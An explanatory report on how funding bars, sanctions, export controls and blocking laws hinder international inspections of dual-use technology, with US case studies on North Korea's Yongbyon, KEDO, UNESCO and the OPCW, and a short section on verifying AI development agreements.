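# How jurisdictional and funding restrictions affect international verification of dual-use technology

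## What does an inspection need, and which laws can block it?

International verification means gathering evidence so that one party can judge whether another is keeping an agreement. Much of it concerns dual-use technology, which has both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or, with more passes, for bombs, and a rocket that launches a satellite can also carry a warhead. Because the equipment looks much the same in either use, a state that wants reassurance about another usually has to send inspectors or rely on an organisation that does. National laws govern the money, visas, instruments and permission that inspectors need.

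The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting, together known as safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Its inspectors monitored the destruction of the stockpiles that member states declared, and still visit civilian chemical plants to check that nobody makes weapons there.

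The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that detects the shock waves, sounds and radioactive traces of nuclear explosions. It cannot carry out on-site inspections until its treaty enters into force. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force because several states that must ratify it have not done so.

### The seven requirements

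The IAEA's 1972 model safeguards agreement, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), is the template for the agency's agreements with states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its clauses show that an inspection needs a legal mandate, money, inspectors, travel and entry, equipment, access to the site, and somewhere to analyse the evidence. The chemical weapons treaty covers similar subjects. Its *Part II : General Rules of Verification*, hosted on acts.co.za, has headings for the designation of inspectors, their immunities, the activities before an inspection and its conduct.

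An inspection's mandate comes from the safeguards agreement. Under the model text, a state accepts safeguards on the nuclear material in all its civilian nuclear work, whether that work is on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control abroad. These three categories leave few gaps when everyone agrees who governs a place, but problems arise when two governments claim the same one.

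Under the model, each side bears its own expenses, and the agency pays for any extra measurements or samples that its inspectors request. Most of the inspectors' costs therefore come out of the agency's budget, which its members' dues fund. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that the United States and China together owe 45 percent of that budget and have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not yet paid, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a statement to the agency's governing board. Inspections can run short of money even when no law forbids paying for them.

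Inspectors need the consent of the state they will inspect. In a procedure called inspector designation, the agency's director general sends the state each candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state can also object at any later time, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede the inspections, the director general can take the matter to the governing board.

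An accepted inspector may still need a visa, which the state must grant "as quickly as possible", but with no set deadline. The agency need give only 24 hours' notice for some routine inspections, but this short notice is of little use if the visa takes a month. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement with wider inspection rights, addresses this by committing the state to issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards.

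The agency may arrange to use its own measuring and surveillance equipment, but it can leave a camera or seal behind only if the state agrees in a separate technical annex. On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to the "strategic points" fixed in that annex, and the state may send officials to accompany them. Inspectors may not operate the plant. If a state claims that unusual circumstances require tighter limits, the two sides must work out how the agency can still do its job.

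Finally, an inspection needs a way to ship samples to a laboratory, which the model agreement provides for. The agency analyses environmental samples, such as dust from a wall, at its own clean laboratory or at certified laboratories in member states. A state may keep design information it considers especially sensitive on its own premises, where inspectors can re-examine it when they need to.

### Which laws block which requirement

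A spending bar is a law by which the funder forbids the use of public money for a named purpose, country or organisation. A cooperation bar, normally imposed by the inspector's home state, forbids an agency or its staff from working with a named state or its institutions. The two often overlap because a legislature can impose a cooperation bar as a condition of funding.

Sanctions forbid or penalise dealings with a named country, company or person. Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. They also cover deemed exports, in which someone releases controlled know-how to a foreign national inside the country. Either kind of restriction may come from the inspector's home state or from any state whose banks, airlines or instrument makers the inspection depends on.

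A blocking law is a law of the inspected country that forbids giving foreigners access, records or samples. Iran is a recent example. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, records that Iran's president signed a law on 2 July 2025 suspending cooperation with the agency, and that the director general replied that nothing could suspend the safeguards agreement. In Iran Watch's *U.S. Statement* (2025), the United States told the agency's board that the law placed "undue conditions" on cooperation. By November 2026 the agency still could not verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium. It is hard to tell how much of that is due to the law. The agency had already decided at the end of June 2025 to withdraw its inspectors for safety after Israeli and American air strikes, and Tehran has since given the American military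 threat as its reason for keeping inspections suspended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

When two governments claim the same territory, each may welcome inspectors and object only to the other's signature on the paperwork. The IAEA has kept staff at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant during the war, and UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025) describes the agency as working with both Ukraine and Russia at the Russian-occupied site. This cooperation does not settle who legally governs the territory. In June 2026 a delegation at the agency's board questioned Ukraine's borders, and the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026) contains the reply.

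| Requirement | What can block it | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Territorial dispute; law suspending cooperation | Rival claimants; inspected state |
| Money | Spending bar; sanctions on payments | Funder; states whose banks handle the payments |
| Inspectors | Cooperation bar; refusal of designation | Inspector's home state; inspected state |
| Travel and entry | Sanctions or travel ban; visa refusal | Inspector's home state; inspected state |
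| Equipment | Export controls; sanctions; customs rules | Supplier's state; inspected state |
| Access to the site | Blocking law | Inspected state |
| Analysis of evidence | Blocking law; export or import controls | Inspected state; laboratory's host state |

The right-hand column shows whom the inspectorate has to persuade. An inspected state that breaks its agreement has to answer to the inspectorate's governing board. A legislature that bans its own officials from spending money usually breaks no agreement with the inspected state, and neither the inspectorate nor the inspected state can lift the ban.

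### How a US appropriations condition works

The US Constitution bars money from leaving the Treasury without an appropriation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Duration of Availability* defines as a legal provision that lets the government take on financial obligations and make payments. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* notes that the Purpose Statute limits agencies to spending the money on the purposes for which Congress appropriated it. Congress can therefore control what an agency does by adding one sentence to a spending act, such as "none of the funds in this act may be used for [activity]."

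The funding condition leaves the activity lawful for anyone who has other money, but it sets the sum available to the agency for that activity at zero. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend or commit more than the available sum, so any spending on the activity breaks the Act. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, explained this reasoning to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The case concerned a White House office that had spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials despite such a condition. The small amount did not excuse the violation, and an agency that breaks the Act in this way must report it to the President and Congress.

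On paper, most conditions of this kind last only one year. Congress has drafted its regular appropriations acts for a single fiscal year since 1789, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts*, and a condition is presumed to expire with the year unless Congress uses what lawyers call words of futurity. GAO's *Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* (2007), an opinion about a database of gun traces, shows that a ban on funds "under this or any other Act" lapses with the year, but that adding "with respect to any fiscal year" makes it permanent.

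A condition that lapses may also return if Congress repeats it in the next act or passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that extends the previous year's funding and its conditions. An inspectorate planning several years of work in one country therefore has to check the wording of each year's act rather than assume that a bar will end or continue.

### Waivers and standing exemptions

A waiver is a power, granted by the law itself or by a later law, to set a restriction aside in a given case. A standing exemption is a permanent clause that keeps inspection work outside the restriction, so no case-by-case approval is needed. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (2010) describes both mechanisms in US sanctions on trade in missile technology, although those provisions did not concern inspections. A foreign seller was automatically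 exempt if the buyer was in a country that adhered to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. Where no exception in the law applied, the President could still waive the sanctions, for instance by certifying to Congress that a waiver was essential to national security.

For an inspectorate, a waiver differs from a standing exemption mainly in that it takes time and needs an official willing to sign and defend it. A waiver can fit circumstances that nobody foresaw, but one that requires a certification to Congress is unlikely to arrive within 24 hours' notice. A standing exemption applies from the first day, but lawyers may disagree about what its wording covers, such as whether repairing a camera counts as inspection.

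Some restrictions contain neither. Only a later act of Congress could lift the condition in Armstrong's case, and Congress also used a later law to provide a waiver for work at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site.

### The terms for AI

Artificial intelligence is a newer dual-use technology with no inspectorate comparable to the IAEA. An AI model consists largely of its model weights, the numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A training run is the computation that produces those numbers. The largest runs occupy thousands of AI chips, processors built for this kind of arithmetic, for weeks or months in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The finished weights are a computer file that anyone who has it can copy. A safety audit is an outside examination of an AI system, or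 of its developer's safeguards, for dangerous capabilities or failures.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how states might check one another's AI work. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. They could also check that no training run exceeds an agreed amount of computation, or test a finished model, though they would then have to confirm that it was the model actually in use. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the technical methods needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for them. If so, the laws on entry, equipment and evidence matter more for AI while remote checking is immature.

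### One inspection, from budget to laboratory

Suppose an international inspectorate wants to check a uranium enrichment plant in the country of Karsia. Another country, Velland, pays a quarter of the inspectorate's budget, and its legislature has just amended its spending act to prohibit the use of its money for activities in Karsia. This is a spending bar, imposed by the funder. The inspectorate can still go ahead if other members' dues cover the inspection and it can show that Velland's money went elsewhere.

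The plant stands in a province that both Karsia and a neighbouring state claim. The neighbour protests that an agreement with Karsia gives the inspectorate no right to inspect there. The inspectorate replies that Karsia controls the plant, whoever owns the land, and proceeds.

The best centrifuge specialist on the inspectorate's list is a Velland civil servant on loan. Velland's cooperation bar forbids her to work with Karsian officials, so she drops out. The inspectorate proposes a man from a third country. Karsia takes the full 30 days to refuse him and another 30 to accept the next candidate, who then still needs a visa. When he gets it, the inspectorate's bank declines to pay for his hotel, because Velland's sanctions cover the hotel's owner and the bank does business in Velland.

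The inspector's radiation detector comes from a Velland manufacturer and needs an export licence. Training him at the factory to recalibrate it also needs a licence, because explaining controlled know-how to a foreigner there counts as an export, known as a "deemed export".

An IAEA inspector arrives at a plant in the hypothetical state of Karsia. The safeguards agreement already gives him access, but a new Karsian statute requires the national security council to approve every visit, so he waits four days. Once inside, he wipes surfaces with cotton swabs and seals the swabs in bags. They cannot leave without a sampling certificate, which has its own entry in the IAEA's model arrangements, and Karsia's blocking law treats dust from the plant as a state secret. Even if Karsia releases the swabs, the country that hosts the laboratory must still let them in.

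If each of the seven requirements has a 90% chance of being met, independently of the others, the swabs reach the laboratory about 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power). But real obstacles are seldom independent. For example, the dispute that leads Velland's legislature to cut off funding will probably slow its export licences too, so a waiver for the funding alone may still leave the inspector unable to start because his detector hasn't been licensed.

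## What happens when a government may not spend money in the inspected country?

In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down and disable its plutonium plants at Yongbyon, and the United States agreed to help. But North Korea had tested a nuclear device four months earlier, and under a 1994 US law, that test ended almost all American aid to the country, including aid for disabling its nuclear plants.

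### What the Glenn Amendment forbids

The law is section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act, known as the Glenn Amendment, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*. It requires the President to impose sanctions "forthwith" once he determines that a non-nuclear-weapon state has detonated a nuclear device. The government must stop assistance under the Foreign Assistance Act, apart from food and humanitarian aid. It must also deny the country financial assistance from "any department, agency, or instrumentality", with exceptions for medicine, humanitarian aid, farm credits and certain intelligence activities. Finally, it must stop arms sales and the export of specific goods and technology, which could include equipment for a disablement team.

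The section uses the definition in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. North Korea therefore remained a "non-nuclear-weapon" state under the section even after it tested a bomb.

None of the exceptions mentions disarmament or verification. In 2001 Congress did exempt conservation programmes for rhinoceroses, tigers, Asian elephants and great apes from any sanctions under the section. Under the Glenn Amendment, an agency could therefore fund tiger conservation in a country that had tested a nuclear bomb, but could not pay to disable the country's reactor.

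The section lets the President delay the sanctions for up to 30 days of congressional session. The President can then waive them only if Congress passes a joint resolution allowing it. Otherwise the sanctions take effect, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the section gives no other way to suspend or end them. By the time of the Yongbyon agreement, the administration needed either a new law or money that the existing law did not restrict.

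### Which agencies could pay

The Department of Energy had the specialists in its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), but it could not spend its funds in North Korea without a waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. NNSA staff still advised the American negotiators and worked in teams at Yongbyon, and the agency put its costs at about $15 million. That money presumably went to its own staff and preparations outside the country, since the law barred aid to North Korea but not salaries for American officials.

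A separate provision in the Department of Defense's 2008 appropriations act forbade assistance to North Korea "unless specifically appropriated for that purpose". Yet in that year's defence authorisation act, Congress encouraged the department to consider work there under Cooperative Threat Reduction, the programme that had helped dismantle Soviet weapons. Senator Richard Lugar proposed authorising the programme to override other laws so that it could do the work.

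The State Department already had a fund with such a power. Congress created the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund in 1992, mainly with the former Soviet Union in mind. Its money is available "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which lets officials spend it even where another statute forbids it. The founding act limited this override to money for fiscal year 1993 and to work in the former Soviet states, according to the U.S. Code. Congress has since granted a broader override in its annual appropriations acts, according to GAO's *Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund* (2012). Those acts also let the fund work anywhere in the world and keep unspent money from one year to the next. GAO cited North Korea as an example of a country where the fund had paid for projects despite sanctions.

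This arrangement attaches a standing exemption to a fund instead of to a restriction. Officials needed a review panel's recommendation and an under secretary's approval, and then had to give Congress 15 days' notice, but they did not have to ask Congress to set the Glenn Amendment aside. In urgent cases the panel could skip its formal meeting. The process was too slow for an inspection at 24 hours' notice, but quick enough for a project lasting months.

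The Congressional Research Service's figures show how the costs were divided:

| Payer | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund | About $20 million for fiscal 2007 and $25 million for fiscal 2008 | North Korean labour, equipment and fuel for disablement |
| NNSA | About $15 million | Support for the disablement phase |
| United States, through the IAEA | $1.8 million | Monitoring at Yongbyon |
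| European Union, through the IAEA | About $2.2 million | Monitoring the shutdown |
| Japan, through the IAEA | $0.5 million | Monitoring at Yongbyon |

The State Department paid the North Korean government for the labour of the North Korean workers who carried out the disablement, a kind of payment that the Glenn Amendment would otherwise have stopped. American technical teams oversaw the work on site. Disablement put the plants out of use but, unlike dismantlement, could later be reversed. One of the main tasks was to remove the spent fuel rods. In June 2008 North Korea said that 80% of the disablement steps were complete. The IAEA had separately verified the shutdown of the plutonium plants and sealed them in July 2007.

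### Why the fund was not enough

Dismantling the plants and removing the plutonium would have cost far more. NNSA estimated that it could need over $360 million in fiscal 2009 alone if North Korea agreed to the work. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that dismantling Yongbyon would cost about $575 million over roughly four years. That is almost as much as the fund received from 1994 to 2012 for projects all over the world, which was $597 million by GAO's count. The most it received in any year between 2007 and 2012 was $118 million.

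Congress had also meant the fund for emergencies. Kohlmeier, in *GAO Report Discloses Problems With State Department Nonproliferation Program*, describes an earlier GAO finding that the fund was legally supporting some long-term programmes, but these did not seem to fit its expected mission. The State Department's internal watchdog, the OIG, recommended that the fund record which legal provisions it was setting aside each time it used the override. Without such a record, Congress would find it hard to tell which restrictions the fund was overriding, or how often.

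### The 2008 waiver

The Bush administration began asking Congress for a waiver at the end of 2007, as Crail reported in *House Agrees on NK Sanctions Waiver* (2008). Some Republicans thought the administration was too eager to make concessions to North Korea, and the request gave them leverage. The version the House passed in May 2008 also set conditions for removing North Korea from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. The President would have to certify, among other things, that North Korea had fully declared its nuclear programmes and had stopped transferring nuclear-weapons technology.

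Senator Sam Brownback proposed an amendment limiting the spending to "nuclear material and verification". The Department of Energy warned that this would prevent it from buying equipment needed to disable and dismantle the plants, and the Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the amendment by 23 votes to 6.

The waiver became law on 30 June 2008 as part of a supplementary spending act, without the conditions about the terrorism list. It allowed the President to lift several of the Glenn sanctions for aid related to carrying out and verifying North Korea's 2005 promise to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes, or to eliminating its ability to develop or keep weapons of mass destruction.

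Before lifting the sanctions on arms-list items or controlled exports, the President had to certify that the waiver was in the national security interest and that the government would take all reasonable steps to keep the goods from strengthening North Korea's armed forces. The waiver did not cover lethal weapons, and it expired after five years. William Tobey, an NNSA official, had estimated that dismantlement would take about that long, depending on North Korea's cooperation.

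The waiver also did not cover sanctions for any nuclear test after the day it became law. By mid-May 2009, the President had still not used it. North Korea tested again later that month, and the President could not waive the sanctions for that test, although the waiver was not due to expire for another four years.

### Did money or politics end the work?

North Korea slowed the disablement several times, and some of its complaints were about money. Under the 2007 agreement, the other five countries in the talks (the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea) were to supply a million tons of fuel oil or equivalent aid. In June 2008 North Korea complained that it had received only 36% of this aid. By March 2009 it had received 690,000 tons' worth, and Japan had sent nothing because of a dispute over Japanese citizens North Korea had abducted.

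The fuel was a reward for disabling the plants, and its funding was separate from that for the work on site. Congress had overridden the Glenn Amendment for the American fuel money, and the United States delivered its full 200,000 tons by December 2008, so the amendment did not cause the shortfall in fuel deliveries.

The later delays were mainly political. North Korea held up the work in August, September and October 2008 during disputes over the terrorism list and how to verify its nuclear declaration. The United States held back fuel during the same period. It resumed shipments after reaching an informal agreement on verification, but in November North Korea denied having accepted the measures the United States wanted. Talks in December did not resolve the disagreement. North Korea launched a rocket on 5 April 2009. When the UN Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea responded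 by leaving the talks and telling the American and international inspectors to leave the country.

The work therefore ended for political reasons. The disarmament fund could still pay for it, and the President had left the waiver unused for nine months. Even with a larger budget in 2007, the Americans could have removed the plutonium before relations broke down only if North Korea had agreed to the next phase, and the two sides could not even agree on how to verify the declaration. The spending bar limited what the United States could have done after a settlement, but there is little sign that it prevented a settlement.

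The Obama administration had asked Congress for more money in case the talks resumed, including $34.5 million for the Department of Energy's work in North Korea. After the expulsion, committees in both chambers removed the department's money and reduced the request for the disarmament fund, but let the fund spend the rest in North Korea. By 2014 the administration had not requested any more money for denuclearisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (2014).

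### An earlier workaround: the energy consortium

The United States had already tried paying through another body. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each. The United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to supply the oil and reactors, and the European Union later joined its board. The Glenn Amendment did not apply because North Korea had not yet tested a bomb, but Congress was reluctant to fund the deal and US law restricted nuclear exports.

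KEDO could sign a supply agreement with North Korea in its own name and hire the Korean Electric Power Company as its main contractor. The United States paid only for fuel oil and KEDO's administration, about $404 million over the life of the project. The reactors could therefore proceed without construction funding from Congress.

Congress could still put conditions on the American share, and did so every year from 1998 until the funding stopped. *Implementing the DPRK Nuclear Deal* (Sokolski, 2000) describes the conditions on $35 million for 2000. To release the first $10 million, the President had to certify that North Korea was complying with the 1994 agreement and was not seeking the ability to enrich uranium. He could waive these certifications if he judged it "vital to the national security interest".

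In February 2000 President Clinton certified that North Korea was complying with the agreement, but waived the certification about enrichment because the evidence was "inconclusive". Two senior members of the House asked how he could be sure that North Korea was complying if he was unsure about enrichment. Clinton was also prepared to waive a certification that North Korea had ended its nuclear weapons programme, to release the remaining $25 million. The waivers allowed funding to continue but reduced support in Congress. In May the House voted 374 to 6 to require both chambers to approve the President's findings before any American nuclear cooperation with North Korea.

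Using a consortium did not remove the restrictions on its suppliers. The reactors were of American design and needed American components, which required export licences and a formal nuclear cooperation agreement with North Korea. A 1999 law also required the President to certify first that North Korea was fully complying with its safeguards agreement. IAEA officials told congressional staff that they would need at least two years of full access to verify this, while some administration officials thought 90 days might be enough. Under the IAEA's estimate, inspectors needed almost complete access by mid-2001 for the first reactor to open in 2007.

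Insurance caused another delay, because General Electric would not sell the project about $30 million worth of steam turbines unless someone protected the company from liability for a nuclear accident. The administration wanted to provide that protection under a law meant for clean-up work at defence sites, but the House voted 334 to 85 to forbid this use of the law.

KEDO stopped shipping fuel in October 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Clinton had earlier found the evidence of enrichment inconclusive. North Korea expelled inspectors from Yongbyon that December and restarted its plants. KEDO had helped sustain a freeze for about eight years, but it never delivered the reactors, and its members formally ended the project in 2005.

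### An exemption written beforehand

Under the current text of Section 307 of the Foreign Assistance Act, in the U.S. Code's *Withholding of United States proportionate share for certain programs of international organizations*, the United States withholds its share of funding for international organisations' programmes for Burma, North Korea, Syria, Iran, Cuba and the Palestine Liberation Organization. This applies only to funds authorised by the same part of the act. If an organisation spent $10 million on a programme in Syria and the United States normally paid a quarter from those funds, the United States would withhold $2.5 million.

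Section 307 exempts contributions to the IAEA, so it did not prevent the United States from giving the agency $1.8 million to monitor Yongbyon, even though North Korea is on the section's list. The contribution required no certification or new law.

Congress partly reversed the exemption for Cuba, so the withholding does apply to IAEA programmes there. But the law still lets American money fund programmes that dismantle nuclear facilities or inspect their safety, and "inspections and similar activities" meant to prevent a listed country from developing nuclear weapons. This exception doesn't cover two Cuban sites, the Juragua power plant and the Pedro Pi research centre, so the law withholds money even for inspections there until Cuba ratifies one of two non-proliferation treaties, negotiates full safeguards and adopts international safety standards.

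Under a different clause for Iran, the Secretary of State can restore the withholding for IAEA programmes there if he finds that they conflict with American non-proliferation and safety goals, would teach Iran skills relevant to nuclear weapons, or serve as cover for acquiring sensitive technology. Each finding lasts one year. The clause lacks the protection given to inspections in Cuba. An ordinary inspection is unlikely to meet any of these tests, but an IAEA training project might. Under a companion provision in the U.S. Code, the American representative must oppose IAEA programmes that the Secretary has found inconsistent with the non-proliferation and safety goals.

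If the Glenn Amendment had included a clause like the Cuban one, covering both inspection and dismantlement, the Department of Energy could have begun planning and buying equipment as soon as North Korea agreed to disable Yongbyon. Instead, the administration spent about six months during the talks obtaining a waiver, and critics used the request to seek concessions on the terrorism list. North Korea could also see that American help with the next phase depended on a vote in Congress.

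Legislators still have a reason to prefer waivers, because if they write an exemption years in advance, they give up the chance to judge a particular deal. The certifications for KEDO, for example, forced a President to admit in writing what he did not know about enrichment. A narrow exemption for inspection and dismantlement would preserve most of that control, since Congress could still refuse money for fuel oil or reactors. The exemption would not help if another law cut off all funding to the inspecting organisation, and it would have to name the work to be done as well as the organisation. The IAEA's exemption in section 307 covered its monitoring at Yongbyon but did not help the American specialists who were to dismantle the plants.

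## What happens when a law cuts off the inspecting organisation?

Two US laws can stop American payments to an international organisation because of whom it admits as a member. The laws apply whatever work the organisation does, so an inspectorate could lose its largest contributor over a membership vote unrelated to inspections.

### The two membership laws

Both laws appear as notes in the United States Code's *Authorization of appropriations; payment of expenses* (2009). The 1990 law bars funds for the United Nations or any of its specialised agencies if it gives the Palestine Liberation Organization "the same standing as member states". The 1994 law forbids "any voluntary or assessed contribution" to an affiliated UN organisation that grants full membership as a state to a group without "the internationally recognized attributes of statehood", for as long as that membership lasts.

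Assessed contributions are a member's dues, and voluntary contributions are gifts on top of them. The Congressional Research Service describes the dues as a legal obligation that a country accepts when it joins. Once either law applies, American officials have to break that obligation in order to obey Congress.

Neither law contains a waiver. Both belong to acts that authorise State Department programmes, not to annual spending acts, so they do not lapse at the end of the fiscal year. The 1990 law also lets the department move the blocked money to its other accounts, so the department loses little by complying.

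The laws took effect at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, in October 2011, when its members admitted Palestine. The vote was 107 to 14, with 52 abstentions, according to JNS's *U.S. could lose clout in U.N. if Israeli-Palestinian conflict negotiations fail*. The United States had been paying about 22% of UNESCO's regular budget and stopped at once. It also withheld its voluntary contributions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership in the United Nations and Its Specialized Agencies*.

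Palestine remained a member of UNESCO. The United States lost its vote there in 2013 because it had not paid, and in 2017 it announced that it would leave. The Obama administration had repeatedly asked Congress to change the law, and Congress refused, according to Human Rights Voices. Congress did not let the President waive both laws for UNESCO until December 2022, and the United States rejoined the following year. It now plans to leave again by the end of 2026, according to the Pew Research Center's *How the United Nations is funded, and who pays the most* (2025).

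### Why the OPCW kept its American money

Palestine first applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention on 29 December 2017, then withdrew its application on 8 January 2018. It had joined more than 50 international agreements since 2012, and this was the only one on which it reversed its decision, according to Arms Control Law's *Palestine’s withdrawal of its instrument of accession to the CWC (Part 2)*. It applied again in May and became the OPCW's 193rd member on 16 June (OPCW, *State of Palestine Joins the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, 2018).

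A US official said at the time that the government would review whether its funding laws applied, according to *US weighs UN funding cuts after Palestinians join agencies*. The government does not seem to have published the result, but it kept paying.

The OPCW may fall outside both laws because of how they are worded. The 1990 law covers the UN and its 15 specialised agencies (Congressional Research Service, 2021), which do not include the OPCW. The 1994 law covers any "affiliated organization", a looser term, but the State Department could argue that the OPCW, as an independent treaty body, is not affiliated. Lawyers could also argue that the OPCW did not "grant" Palestine anything, because a state that joins the convention becomes a member automatically, without a vote.

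The Obama administration set a precedent in 2016 when it kept funding the UN climate convention after Palestine joined, arguing that the convention was a treaty and not an organisation. A group of senators demanded a cut-off. Arms Control Law's *Palestine* (2018) points out that, of the treaties Palestine had applied to join, only the chemical weapons treaty had a dedicated organisation, so the climate argument would have been harder to reuse.

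Some advocates think both decisions were wrong. *Palestinian Membership in UN Agencies* (2024), from the Kohelet Policy Forum, an Israeli think tank, treats the cut-offs as mandatory and counts the OPCW among the bodies affected. The text of the 1994 law does not rule out that reading, so the OPCW's American funding depends partly on an interpretation that a later administration could abandon without asking Congress.

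### What full IAEA membership would trigger

The IAEA is not a specialised agency either, so the 1990 law probably would not apply to it. The 1994 law is a greater risk. A 1972 provision caps American payments at 25% of the budget of the UN "or any affiliated agency", but allows payments to the IAEA to exceed the cap. Congress would hardly have needed that exception unless it regarded the IAEA as affiliated.

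The argument about granting membership would not help the IAEA, because its board must recommend new members and its General Conference must approve them. Section 307's exemption for the IAEA would not help either, because it applies only to that section.

A law cutting off the IAEA would require the United States to withhold its dues, which make up about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, and its voluntary contributions. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a record of US budget allocations, lists $95 million for the IAEA from a nonproliferation account in 2026. The agency's safeguards agreements would still oblige it to do the same inspections, but with much less money.

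Palestine appears to have remained an observer at the IAEA. It signed a safeguards agreement with the agency in 2019, and such an agreement does not require membership, so the agency can take on a role in checking Palestinian nuclear material without triggering the cut-off. The United States vetoed the Palestinian application to the UN in April 2024, as the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Membership* (2024) records, but it could not veto an application for full membership of the IAEA.

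### A narrower limit on the CTBTO

Congress has restricted the CTBTO's funding according to how the organisation spends it. In February 2017, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Joe Wilson proposed ending all US funding except for the organisation's sensor network, the International Monitoring System. They proposed this because the United States had not ratified the test-ban treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Republicans Seek to Cut CTBTO Funds* (2017).

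The House included the restriction in its defence bill. The Senate's bill did not, but the negotiators who merged the two kept it as section 1279E (Arms Control Association, *Final NDAA Restricts CTBTO Funding*). The restriction was still law in June 2026, when Foster proposed repealing it in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

The exception for sensors does not cover most of the preparation for on-site inspections: training inspectors, testing their equipment and running practice inspections. Sensors can locate an underground explosion, but proving that it was nuclear may require inspectors to search the site for radioactive gas. The exception also excludes the CTBTO's work to promote the treaty.

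How much this matters depends on the accounting. Suppose the CTBTO spends $100 million a year, including $70 million on sensors, and the United States owes $22 million. All $22 million can go towards sensors, while other members' dues pay for inspection training. The organisation loses money only if the United States subtracts the share that would have gone to inspections.

The Arms Control Association expected that the law might not materially change funding for the sensors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that the sensor network could not be separated from the rest of the organisation, which needs scientists and analysts to interpret the data and explain it to member states.

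It is hard to find work that stopped because of the 2017 law. The Bush administration had already decided in August 2001 not to fund inspection-related activities, according to the Arms Control Association. Seven years later the organisation still ran a large practice inspection at a former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. No real inspection has been missed, because the treaty is not in force. The more likely effects are that inspectors would be less prepared if it ever did enter into force, and that the United States has less say in how they train.

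### Withdrawals and arrears in 2025 and 2026

The larger shortages of the past two years arose mostly because the US government chose not to pay, not because of the membership laws. The United States paid the UN nothing in 2025, according to *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (Amiri and Lee, 2026), and in July of that year Congress took back about $1 billion in UN funding it had already approved. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, as The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026) reports.

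The United States remained a member of the IAEA and the OPCW but fell behind on its dues. In November 2025, IAEA members heard that late payments had caused a "serious liquidity situation", according to EEAS's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). By June 2026, the agency's director general was warning that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon, The Korea Times reports. China was also paying late, so American policy explains only part of the shortage.

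The American share of the problem is easier to measure at the OPCW. The figures in this table come from Reuters' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), except for the donations, which come from El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب* (2026).

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| OPCW budget for 2026 | €83 million |
| Missing from the budget in November | About €21 million |
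| US dues for 2026 | €17 million |
| US dues unpaid as of October | About €13.6 million |
| Reserve, now spent | €8 million |
| German and Spanish donations in November | €1.75 million |

The United States thus accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, puts the American dues at about $90 million. That figure is probably a mistake, because it is close to the OPCW's whole budget. According to both reports, the United States had paid about a fifth of its dues.

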